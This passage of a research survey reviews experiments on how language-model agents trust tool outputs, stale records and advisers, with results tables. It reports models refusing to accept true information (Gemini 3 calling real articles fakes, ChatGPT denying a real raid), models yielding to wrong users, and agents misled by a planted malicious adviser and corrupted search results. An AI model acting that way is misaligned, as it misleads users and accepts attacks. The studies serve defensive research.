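| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

COMPARE produced the lowest adoption rate in search, but it seems to have made agents less trusting overall without improving their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones (measured by d′). If accuracy on correct outputs stands in for the share of correct outputs that agents accept, d′ in search is 0.88 both with no instruction and with COMPARE, and 1.05 with VERIFY. These figures are rough because they pool six models and because an agent can also answer correctly from memory.

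Nearly all of COMPARE's loss of accuracy in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Under COMPARE, this model also saw the planted answers on far fewer questions than under the other instructions, so it probably often answered without searching. The search improvements are also smaller when counting only questions where the agent saw the planted answer both with and without the instruction. On those questions, COMPARE lowered adoption of the planted answer by 5.3 points, VERIFY by 4.0 and DISCLOSE by 2.9.

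COMPARE and VERIFY helped most clearly with the code executor, where each lowered adoption of wrong outputs by about ten points without reducing accuracy. With code, an agent can redo the calculation on its own or by another method. In search, the corrupted tool was the agent's only outside source, so a second query returned the same false answer.

A general reminder to check helps less than VERIFY. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed wrong values about as often with the reminder (59.6%) as without it (60.6%). VERIFY gives more specific instructions, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this is why it worked.

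Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to corrupted search results and told agents to take them into account. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "low", 74.9% with "high" and 75.4% with no label. The "low" label thus reduced adoption by about five points, but agents still adopted most of the results that carried it. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no clear effect. The researchers labeled only corrupted results, so they have no accuracy figure for labeled correct ones. A "low" label might well reduce the use of correct results by just as much.

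### Training and steering

Training on examples did not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained three models in several ways. Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) used successful runs, including some in which a model had resisted a corrupted result. Preference training (DPO) used pairs of responses to the same corrupted result, one that resisted it and one that adopted it. Reward training (GRPO) rewarded correct answers whether the search results were correct or corrupted. The first figure is again accuracy on correct outputs, and the second is adoption of corrupted ones:

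| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Preference training lowered adoption in all three models, but by less than five points. Imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures, perhaps because Qwen3-30B had generated the examples. A fourth method, distillation, trains a model to match a teacher model's probabilities. It reduced the smaller Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on correct outputs from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and slightly raised adoption.

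The training sets were small, with 258 examples for imitation, 327 pairs for preference training and 452 questions for reward training. The results are therefore stronger evidence against training on a few hundred examples than against training in general. None of this training addressed injected instructions, for which developers have separate methods.

The models' internal states looked more promising, because they differed between wrong and correct outputs even when the agent accepted both. Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell corrupted code executor outputs from correct ones, using only runs in which the agent accepted the output. In three models, the probe separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.993 and 1.000.

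They then tried to use this difference to change behaviour. They calculated the average difference in activations between corrupted and correct outputs and added it, at various strengths, while the model was generating its answer. This is called steering. For Qwen3-30B, on 100 new problems:

| Strength | Accuracy, correct outputs | Adoption, corrupted outputs | Accuracy, corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
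| 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |

At the lowest strength, the model answered six more of the 100 problems correctly, which could be due to chance. At full strength, it rejected nearly all outputs, including correct ones. The other two models adopted fewer wrong numbers at some strengths, but their accuracy didn't improve by a useful amount. With Gemma-4-31B, a strength of 0.25 lowered adoption of wrong numbers from 28% to 25%, but also lowered accuracy on corrupted outputs from 17% to 7%.

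Such an accurate probe probably failed to produce a reliable fix for several reasons. A probe can use any trace that a corrupted output leaves in the activations, including traces that don't influence the answer. Steering also adds the same push whether the output is good or bad, so it mostly makes the model more inclined to reject outputs in general, instead of using the probe's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Even when the model rejects a wrong number, it still has to find the right one.

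The probe might work better as an alarm that makes the agent recalculate only when an output looks corrupted. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They also trained the probe on labelled examples of one tool with one kind of fault, so it might miss a false account number.

### When the fallback is poor

Even a filter that never lets a bad output through can make an agent perform worse. Zhang and colleagues randomly corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of search results and added a filter that ran each search twice. If the two results differed too much, the agent got a message that there were no results. The filter never accepted a corrupted result at any of the three rates. At 70%, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8. The Llama model scored only 2.9 without any evidence, so it had little knowledge of its own to use when the filter rejected results.

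The filter also rejected most of the clean results along with the corrupted ones. When 70% of results are corrupted, two independent results are both clean 9% of the time, and the filter accepted 8%.

Qwen2.5-7B's own results varied in the same way. At 70% corruption, the filter raised its success rate by 27.8 points on questions it could usually answer from memory, but the rate fell by 2.7 points on questions it could not, a drop small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it did not consistently meet the threshold they had set in advance. The agent that pays invoices would fall back on the account number in the ledger, which does not help if the supplier really has changed banks.

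## How do agents handle data that was once true?

If a clerk correctly records a supplier's account number and the supplier later changes banks, the record becomes wrong. An agent that checks whether the source was competent and honest will find no fault with it, and a real account number will also pass every check on the content. Agreement between sources helps little. Ten independent records from 2023 are strong evidence of what the number was in 2023, but a single change of bank makes them all wrong. The useful evidence is the record's age and how often that kind of fact changes.

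### How quickly records go out of date

The simplest model supposes that a fact is equally likely to change on any day, however long it has already been true. If such facts last τ days on average, the chance of a change on any one day is about 1/τ, and the chance of t days without a change is about (1 − 1/τ)^t. Unless τ is only a few days, this is very close to

P(still true) = e^(−t/τ)

where e is about 2.718. With a τ of 200 days, a 30-day-old record that was right at the start is still right with probability e^(−0.15), or about 0.86. After 139 days the probability is one half, and after 400 days it is 0.14. Bank accounts last much longer. If 2% of suppliers change banks each year, τ is about 50 years, and a 30-day-old account number has a 99.8% chance of still being right.

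When two honest records disagree, their order matters more than τ. If both were right when someone made them, the fact changed in between, so the older record is wrong unless the fact has changed back. The value of τ then only determines how much to trust the newer one. But the order should depend on when someone last checked the fact, and many web pages show only when someone last edited them. A blogger who copies a 2023 article today publishes 2023 information under today's date.

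Some facts change on a schedule, so assuming a constant rate of change works badly for them. If a shop revises its prices every 1 January, a price recorded in March is as reliable in December as it was in April, but it is out of date a week into the new year. Some events also change many facts at once, as when a merger gives a company a new name, address and bank.

The formula is also misleading when applied to a mix of facts that change at different rates. Suppose half the records in a database have a mean lifetime of 50 days and the other half 2,000 days. The overall average is 1,025 days, which gives a 200-day-old record an 82% chance of being correct. But at that age, 2% of the fast-changing records and 90% of the slow-changing ones are still correct, or 46% overall. An agent therefore needs a separate estimate of τ for each kind of fact.

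### When the model is out of date

A model's own knowledge also goes out of date, because its training data ends at a cutoff date and people use the model for months or years afterwards. If a fact has a mean lifetime of 200 days, what the model learned a year ago is still right with probability e^(−365/200), or about 0.16. An agent should expect search results to contradict the model on facts like this, which partly justifies the higher adoption rates on fast-changing facts.

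Some models have instead treated newer information as a trick. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release that November. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account, in which the model dismissed every article and image he showed it as fake, accused him of making them with generative AI, and pointed to supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. He thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt.

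That caveat doesn't explain a case the writer Alice Blair describes in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The released model edited a newsletter about recent AI news, and its system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model still treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction, but its suggested edits didn't mention this.

Bayes' rule shows how evidence can fail to persuade such a model. Suppose the model puts the chance that the year is 2025 at 1 in 1,000, and someone is 50 times as likely to show it an article dated 2025 if it is 2025 as if it isn't. One article raises the chance to only about 5%, so the model should still be about 95% sure that the article is fake. More articles from the same user add little, because someone who forged one could forge others. Search results don't come through the user, which may be why they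 convinced Gemini. The mistake is in the prior, because people always use a model after its training data ends.

Some chatbots made a similar mistake on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity about the raid. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* reports that ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* adds that ChatGPT attributed the "confusion" partly to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity was also wrong, but Claude and Gemini were not. Another reply, quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, attributed the reports to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

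Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour, given the models' cutoff dates. A cutoff explains why a model has no record of an event, but not why it answers that the event never happened. Unlike Karpathy, Wired gave the chatbots only a question, so its test doesn't show them rejecting documents.

Blair guesses that Gemini 3 was this suspicious because Google trained it on so many artificial tests that it now expects to be in one. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the cause was training against prompt injection.

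### Old and new versions side by side

Most experiments on outdated information give a model the old and new versions of a fact together. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) used texts such as sports biographies, where a player's team changes from year to year, and found that including several versions of a fact in one prompt can mislead a model.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much outdated passages harm answers, using 10,000 questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt included the current date and each passage's last-modified time, and instructed the model to prefer the newest information. The table compares prompts with three passages each, one of them always current. The first figure is the share of correct answers, and the second is the share of wrong or misleading ones. In the remaining cases, the model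 said it was unsure.

| Model | Current passage and two irrelevant ones | Current, outdated and one irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% / 4.3% | 81.1% / 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% / 4.9% | 66.9% / 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% / 4.1% | 54.5% / 19.9% |

The order of the passages also mattered, which suggests that the models weren't relying on the dates alone. Given only the current passage and the outdated one, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70% of questions correctly when the older passage came first and 42% when the newer one came first. Llama-3.1-70B did better with the newer passage first (90% against 75%).

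Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran a similar comparison, giving models four short numbered statements and telling them that higher numbers were newer. When they replaced one irrelevant statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer.

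But many of the "updates" in this test contradict the real world. One changes the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it, to Thomas Kyd. A model that still answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training instead of misjudging which statement is newer. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these explanations.

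### Whether dates help

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that dates help. The test takes real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for, and stores each version as a short sentence. Two models answered questions about the current value of 468 facts. When the models saw stored sentences, the first sentence was always the same for a given question, and it nearly always gave the current value. Only the later sentences and the display of the year varied.

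| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No stored sentences | 8.8% | 24.4% |
| All versions, without years | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| All versions, with years | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Old versions removed, without years | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Without the year, the sentences contain no evidence of which version is current, so the low scores in the second row don't show bad judgement. When the year was included, the models almost always chose correctly. The models Ouyang and colleagues tested did worse even though they also had dates, perhaps because a page's last-modified time is a less direct clue than a year attached to a one-line fact. The dates may still have helped, since Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the same passages without them.

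In StaleBench the newest version is always correct, so a model that picks the latest year gets a perfect score. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested misleading dates in *The Memory Trust Gap*. In one scenario, a calendar entry says a meeting is in Room B and a stored note says Room A. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model never followed a plain outdated note, but always followed the version that looked most current. The smallest followed the plain note 19% of the time and the most current-looking version 63% of the time.

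Hu and Ramachandran also varied the note's features one at a time. Dating it later than the calendar entry made the largest model follow it 56 percentage points more often, and the smallest 26 points. Making its source look official added only 14 and 13 points, respectively. Dating the note just one day later produced nearly the full effect. It is debatable whether this is a failure, because a later note could well report a change of room. The larger models read the dates correctly and acted on them, which is what an agent should do when the dates are genuine.

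Accurate labels for source and date raised the largest model's accuracy on a set of such conflicts from 41% to 95%, and the smallest model's from 49% to 79%. Removing the outdated item raised accuracy to 100% and 95%, respectively. Just telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect.

### What an agent remembers

An agent that keeps notes between sessions will collect several versions of the same fact. It usually searches for notes whose words closely match the question, and old and new versions match about equally well. In Murshed's test, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

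One remedy is to rank newer items higher. Ouyang and colleagues added an age penalty to their search engine. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. If appearing in the top five counts as acceptance, d′ rose from about −0.1 to 0.5, meaning the search better distinguished current documents from outdated ones, and c rose from −1.16 to −0.26, meaning it was less likely to return either.

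Another approach is to delete the old version when a new one arrives, but the memory system must then recognise that two sentences are about the same fact. A method that looked for exact names ranked the current version first for 97% of Murshed's questions, but only 17% when later sentences used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Deletion can also remove too much. One method, which used Qwen2.5-14B to decide what to delete, removed facts about people whom the new sentence didn't mention. For 13% of the facts tested, the search results no longer contained any version.

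Marking old versions as invalid is safer, as long as the agent reads the marks. The memory system Graphiti correctly marked most outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks. When Murshed made the search use them, answer accuracy rose from 59% to 89%.

None of this helps if the new information never mentions the old fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says that they cycle to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg. Both statements are true and have clear dates, but an assistant that plans next week's commute by bike has failed to infer that the injury affects the commute. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios, placed them in long chat histories and asked three questions about each. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

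Gemini's score depended heavily on the type of question. It was right 80.5% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held. It succeeded 63% of the time when it had to take the change into account without a hint, such as when planning a commute. It succeeded 22% of the time when the user's question assumed that the old fact was still true ("Since the user rides a bike every day...").

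Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that decides which old memories to retire whenever new information arrives. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But all 400 scenarios contain an outdated memory, so some of this gain could come from distrusting old memories in general.

### Old data served on purpose

An attacker can mislead an agent with old data that is genuine. In a replay attack, the attacker copies a valid message, such as a signed order to pay £5,000, and sends it again. In a rollback attack, the attacker gives the victim an older version of something it already has, typically software with a flaw that the current version fixes. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the same version so the victim never learns of a newer one. A digital signature alone doesn't stop these attacks, because the owner did sign the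 old data.

One-time numbers protect against replay. The agent sends a new random number with each request, and the supplier's system must include it in the signed reply, so a reply recorded earlier contains the wrong number. Version counters protect against rollback, because the agent can refuse any version lower than the highest it has accepted. They don't stop a freeze, in which the version number never goes down, so the data also needs an expiry date.

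The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates securely, combines version numbers with expiry dates. The publisher signs a small timestamp file that expires soon, for example after a day, and keeps replacing it. This file points to a list of the current version numbers of the publisher's other records. If the timestamp has expired or a version number has gone down, the user's computer refuses the update. An attacker who blocks new files can therefore hide an update only until the last timestamp expires.

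The decay model is a poor guide to how long that period should be, because an attacker may be able to choose when to serve an old record. If a fact has a mean lifetime of 200 days, a correct record has only a 0.5% chance of going out of date within a day, but an attacker who controls the timing will choose the day on which the fact changes.

An agent needs ordinary software to apply these protections. A model that treats 2024 as the current year would accept a record that expired in 2025, so the program that runs the agent should check expiry dates against the computer's clock. That program should also store the highest version number the agent has accepted, since a model that starts each session with an empty prompt has no record of it.

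Even then, the checks show only that data is recent. A fraudster with the supplier's login can publish a false account number with a new date and a higher version number. Expiry dates also make the agent refuse some good data. If the supplier's server breaks down and can't renew its timestamp, the agent must reject a record that is still correct, and it can't tell the breakdown from a freeze attack. A shorter expiry period gives attackers less time but makes such refusals more common.

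## Do language models notice who is speaking and why?

Checking the age of data won't catch a fraudster who publishes a false account number with today's date, but an agent can still consider who published it and why, which Sperber and colleagues call vigilance toward the source. Language models do this when a short description explicitly states the speaker's motive, but they do it much less in the long, messy text that agents usually read.

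### Recommendations with a commission

Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025. The first compared advice with information that nobody meant to share. Two players estimate how many more blue dots than yellow dots are in a series of pictures. The second player gets harder pictures with the same answers. After making a first guess, the second player sees either a number the first player offers as advice or the first player's real answer, obtained by spying. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved their guesses further toward the spied answer than toward the advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when the players competed. Reasoning step by step made both models move further in every condition, and usually much further than people do.

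The second experiment used Oktar and colleagues' test. One of four people recommends an option in finance, property or medicine, and gains one of four amounts for doing so. The model rates the option and, in separate conversations, rates how much it trusts each person and how attractive each reward is. Wu and colleagues put the trust and reward ratings into Oktar and colleagues' formula and compared the formula's predictions with the model's ratings of the options. This tests whether a model's opinion of the option follows from its own opinion of the recommender.

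Four large models without special training in reasoning had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the formula and 0.92 to 0.94 with people's ratings. Reasoning models matched the formula less closely. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini reached correlations of about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when someone made the recommendation to the model itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation.

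In the third experiment, the researchers removed the brand names from 300 sponsored segments of YouTube videos. Three models rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the deal benefited the channel. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the formula averaged 0.06 and never exceeded 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the average to 0.18 and the maximum to 0.31. Transcript length also seemed to matter. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's direct answers correlated with the formula at 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and at zero on the longest quarter.

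This drop is hard to interpret. Every channel had taken money for its recommendation, so motives probably varied less than in the controlled test, which would limit how much of the variation in ratings they could explain. The transcripts also describe the products, and a model that judges a product by its description will depart from a formula that omits it. The correlation also doesn't measure gullibility, since a model that rated every product two points too high could still correlate perfectly. The added sentence made the models' opinions of products more consistent with their opinions of the people selling them. The experiment had no independent measure of the products' quality, so it can't show whether the models' opinions of products also became more accurate.

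### Statistics that look rigorous

In a busier scene, even a disclosed conflict of interest can have almost no effect. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number and the model has to give a single estimate. In one scenario, an analyst puts a start-up's customer retention at 75%, while a senior partner, a bank and a customer put it at 45% to 48%. They measured the analyst's pull on the estimate as

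(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's number and c is the average of the other three. The pull is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's number.

When the analyst alone disagreed with the others, describing a sensible method and giving valid statistics raised the pull by 0.445 on average. Disclosing conflicts of interest among the sources changed it by only 0.056 in the same situation, and by 0.018 across all situations. The disclosures were indirect, such as a remark that a customer had joined one of the start-up's funding rounds, so the model had to work out why they mattered. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, stated each person's reward in their controlled test.

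Pradhan and Goley then gave the analyst impossible statistics. The analyst claims to have studied 2,400 customers and to be 95% confident that retention lies between 74.97% and 75.03%. With that many customers, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. When the researchers showed six models the claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, the models identified this flaw in 95% to 100% of reviews.

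In the chat, five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three quarters of the time. Across three scenarios, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

That average includes flaws that the models could hardly detect. In a marketing scenario, the analyst reports a p-value too small for the study's design, and the models named this flaw in at most 23% of reviews. In the start-up scenario, where the flaw was obvious, the strongest models discounted the figures. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 60% of the total influence with impossible statistics, 60% with no statistics and 72% with valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. These models gave the invented figures no credit but didn't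 penalize the analyst for them, even though a person who makes up a confidence interval may well have made up the estimate too.

The researchers also tried a checklist that named the kinds of error they had planted. The table gives the analyst's pull without and with it:

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
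| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because every model whose trust in impossible statistics clearly fell also trusted valid ones less. But the gap between trust in valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.10 or less to between 0.11 and 0.28, so the checklist did help them tell the two apart. The checklist is an unrealistic remedy, since nobody knows in advance which errors to list. A vaguer instruction to verify that the statistics were consistent widened the gap substantially only for Opus 4.5.

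### How readily models suspect malice

Whether a model notices a motive also depends on how much probability it assigns to malice. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared models with people on stories about whistleblowers. In one story, an insurance employee learns that colleagues have misled customers, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, people had explained in their own words why he acted this way. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of answers from the open model Gemma 4 12B.

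Gemma could attribute malice when the story supplied a motive. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned a hostile motive. When the added sentence was about moving an armchair, the share stayed between 0% and 7%. In a similar story about a doctor, four Claude models from 2026 and five other models also gave whistleblowers lower hostility ratings than people did.

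A model might represent malice internally without reporting it, perhaps because its training discouraged such remarks. To test this, Wu and Shi used probes to measure how strongly Gemma's activations represented each motive, and compared these measurements with Gemma's own ratings. For hostile motives, they found no reliable difference between the two, and so no sign of unreported suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the probe measurements. The probes look for one kind of pattern in one model, and could miss suspicion that takes another form.

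If models are equally inclined to assume good faith in tool outputs, their prior probability of an attack is too low. In the invoice example, a model whose prior for fraud was ten times too low would put the probability of fraud at about 4% instead of 30% after learning of the password reset. It would pay the fraudster even though it had updated correctly on the evidence.

But this inference comes from stories about people who mostly do something admirable. The stories don't establish the whistleblower's true motive, so people may be too suspicious, rather than models too charitable. Also, how often a model's answers mention malice isn't the same as the probability the model assigns to malice.

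Research on lie detection gives the inference some support. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that small models from that period, given a simple prompt, tended to label statements as truthful. Asking them to reason first pushed some of them toward labeling statements as deceptive. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes this truth bias as something models inherit from human language and amplify. But Gemini 3 dismissed genuine articles as forgeries when they contradicted the date it assumed. A model's prior on deception may therefore vary with the kind of situation.

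### Advisers who help or mislead

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to an adviser with undisclosed intentions. The agents had to find a safe download among websites full of viruses, choose the best of several second-hand deals while avoiding a scam, or pick the one code change that safely fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave the agent a suggestion before each decision. It was instructed to help in some runs, and in others to steer the agent away from the best choice or toward the worst. In one malicious message, GPT-5 recommended a classic car at half the usual price and praised its rust-free body.

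The table shows the average share of tasks that six models solved:

| Task | Number of tasks | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Second-hand deals | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code changes | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the average by 40.6 percentage points, and good advice raised it by 19.9. Results for individual models are very uncertain because there were so few tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to 0% on the websites is a difference of three tasks. The overall fall is more convincing because all six models did worse with a malicious adviser on all three kinds of task.

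When asked, the agents could often tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), their ratings averaged −0.47 for the malicious adviser's recommendations and 0.54 for the helpful adviser's. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser too readily. The averages support this, though they don't show how often a model rated a particular bad suggestion highly. Asking for a rating may also prompt an evaluation that the model would otherwise skip. Kanaan and colleagues describe a similar gap between belief and action, in which models carry out requests from notices they have just rated as not credible.

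### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues tried to close this gap with a "vigilance harness", a program that controls what the model sees and combines its answers. At each decision, it makes three separate queries:

1. The first reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. The second sees that action but not the adviser's arguments, and rates its value, v, from −1 to 1.
3. The third chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.

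The program also keeps an estimate, λ, of the probability that the adviser is helpful. It starts at 0.5. The harness treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of the rating if the adviser is helpful, and (1 − v)/2 as its likelihood if the adviser is malicious. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is helpful becomes

p = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The program moves λ only part of the way toward p:

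λ_new = λ + α|v|(p − λ)

The constant α is 0.5, and |v| is the size of the rating regardless of its sign, so a rating near zero hardly changes λ. If the agent and the adviser prefer different actions, the program follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent solves such tasks by itself.

Suppose τ is 0.7 and the second query rates the recommended action at 0.8. Then p is 0.9 and λ rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.66. This is below τ, so the program keeps the agent's own choice. A rating of 0.9 would raise λ to just over 0.70, and the program would follow the adviser.

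The researchers compared the harness with a plain warning, which told agents that the suggestion could be helpful or manipulative and to follow it only if they believed it was right:

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness protected agents much better than the warning did, and the two lowered scores by a similar amount when the advice was good. But both harness scores are close to the 71.2% that agents reached with no adviser. On these figures, unprotected agents do best if fewer than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and agents that ignore every adviser do best if more than about 39% are. The harness does best only between those two rates, and with 24 tasks that advantage could be due to chance.

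The harness ignores so much good advice because of how the formulas limit λ. Choosing a deal or a code change takes a single decision, so λ can move from 0.5 only once and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The program can therefore never pick the adviser's choice over the agent's when τ is 0.8, and always does when τ is 0.2. This matches Robinson and colleagues' results, in which agents with τ at 0.2 solved every one of these tasks with a helpful adviser and none with a malicious one. With τ at 0.8, they did about as well as with no adviser.

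With τ at 0.5, the program follows the adviser whenever the rating is positive, so it relies on the model's evaluation of the advice. Agents then solved 55% to 58% of these two kinds of task with a malicious adviser and 93% to 100% with a helpful one. The average is about 77%, compared with 71% at the researchers' preferred setting and 67% with no adviser. On these tasks the harness can therefore distinguish helpful from malicious advice, as long as τ isn't so high that it blocks nearly all advice.

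The same setting did badly on the websites, where agents solved 46% of the tasks with a malicious adviser and only 33% with a helpful one. The model rated even good steps there at 0.05 on average, perhaps because almost every page looked dangerous. The harness depends on these ratings. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the ratings of bad moves were less accurate, and the plain warning protected agents better than the harness.

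### Correction and manipulation by users

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) asked whether models yield more readily to users who are right than to users who are wrong. They used exam questions, in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, that a model had answered the same way four times in a row. A scripted user then pushed the model toward a wrong answer if it had been right, and toward the right answer if it had been wrong. The user disagreed flatly, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or named a textbook, but never gave an argument.

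Counting a change of answer as acceptance gives a d′ and a c for each model:

| Model | Gave in to a wrong user | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53% to 81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | too close to the ceiling to estimate |

All the models except the GPT-6 pair corrected at least 79% of their errors when the user was right. Llama would have ranked among the best on a test that measured only this. The d′ values compare right and wrong users on different questions, so they also depend on how hard those questions were. Confirming a right answer may be easier for a model than working out why a wrong one is wrong.

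Citing a textbook had a larger effect than disagreeing more forcefully. Compared with plain disagreement, it lowered c in five of the seven models, so they gave in more easily, and it lowered d′ in four (DeepSeek and the three Ministral models). The drop in d′ is surprising because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. The models couldn't open the books, but a model that recognised the real titles could have used them to tell more accurately when the user was right. More forceful disagreement made only Ministral 14B more likely to give in, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to.

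Basta and colleagues tested a remedy they call evidence-gated revision, an instruction for the model to recheck its answer when a user insists, claims expertise or cites the opinions of others, but to change it only if a specific argument or fact holds up. If the user offers neither, the model should ask for their reasoning.

With Llama, this instruction cut the rate of giving in to a wrong user who claimed expertise from 0.97 to 0.11, but it also cut the rate for a right user from 0.99 to 0.38. Llama went from giving in to nearly everybody to resisting most people, including most of those who were right. The new rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.8.

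Of the three models, only Llama reliably improved at discrimination, and part of that gain may come from its scores no longer being at the ceiling. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to give in under every kind of pressure but didn't discriminate better, and its discrimination score (d′) fell by 0.37 under plain disagreement. Ministral 3B gave in about as often as before.

This was a harsh test of the instruction, because the scripted users never offered the arguments the model was told to wait for. The model could recognise that a user was right only by finding its own mistake in an answer it had already given four times. Real users who are right can often explain why, so the instruction might do less harm in practice.

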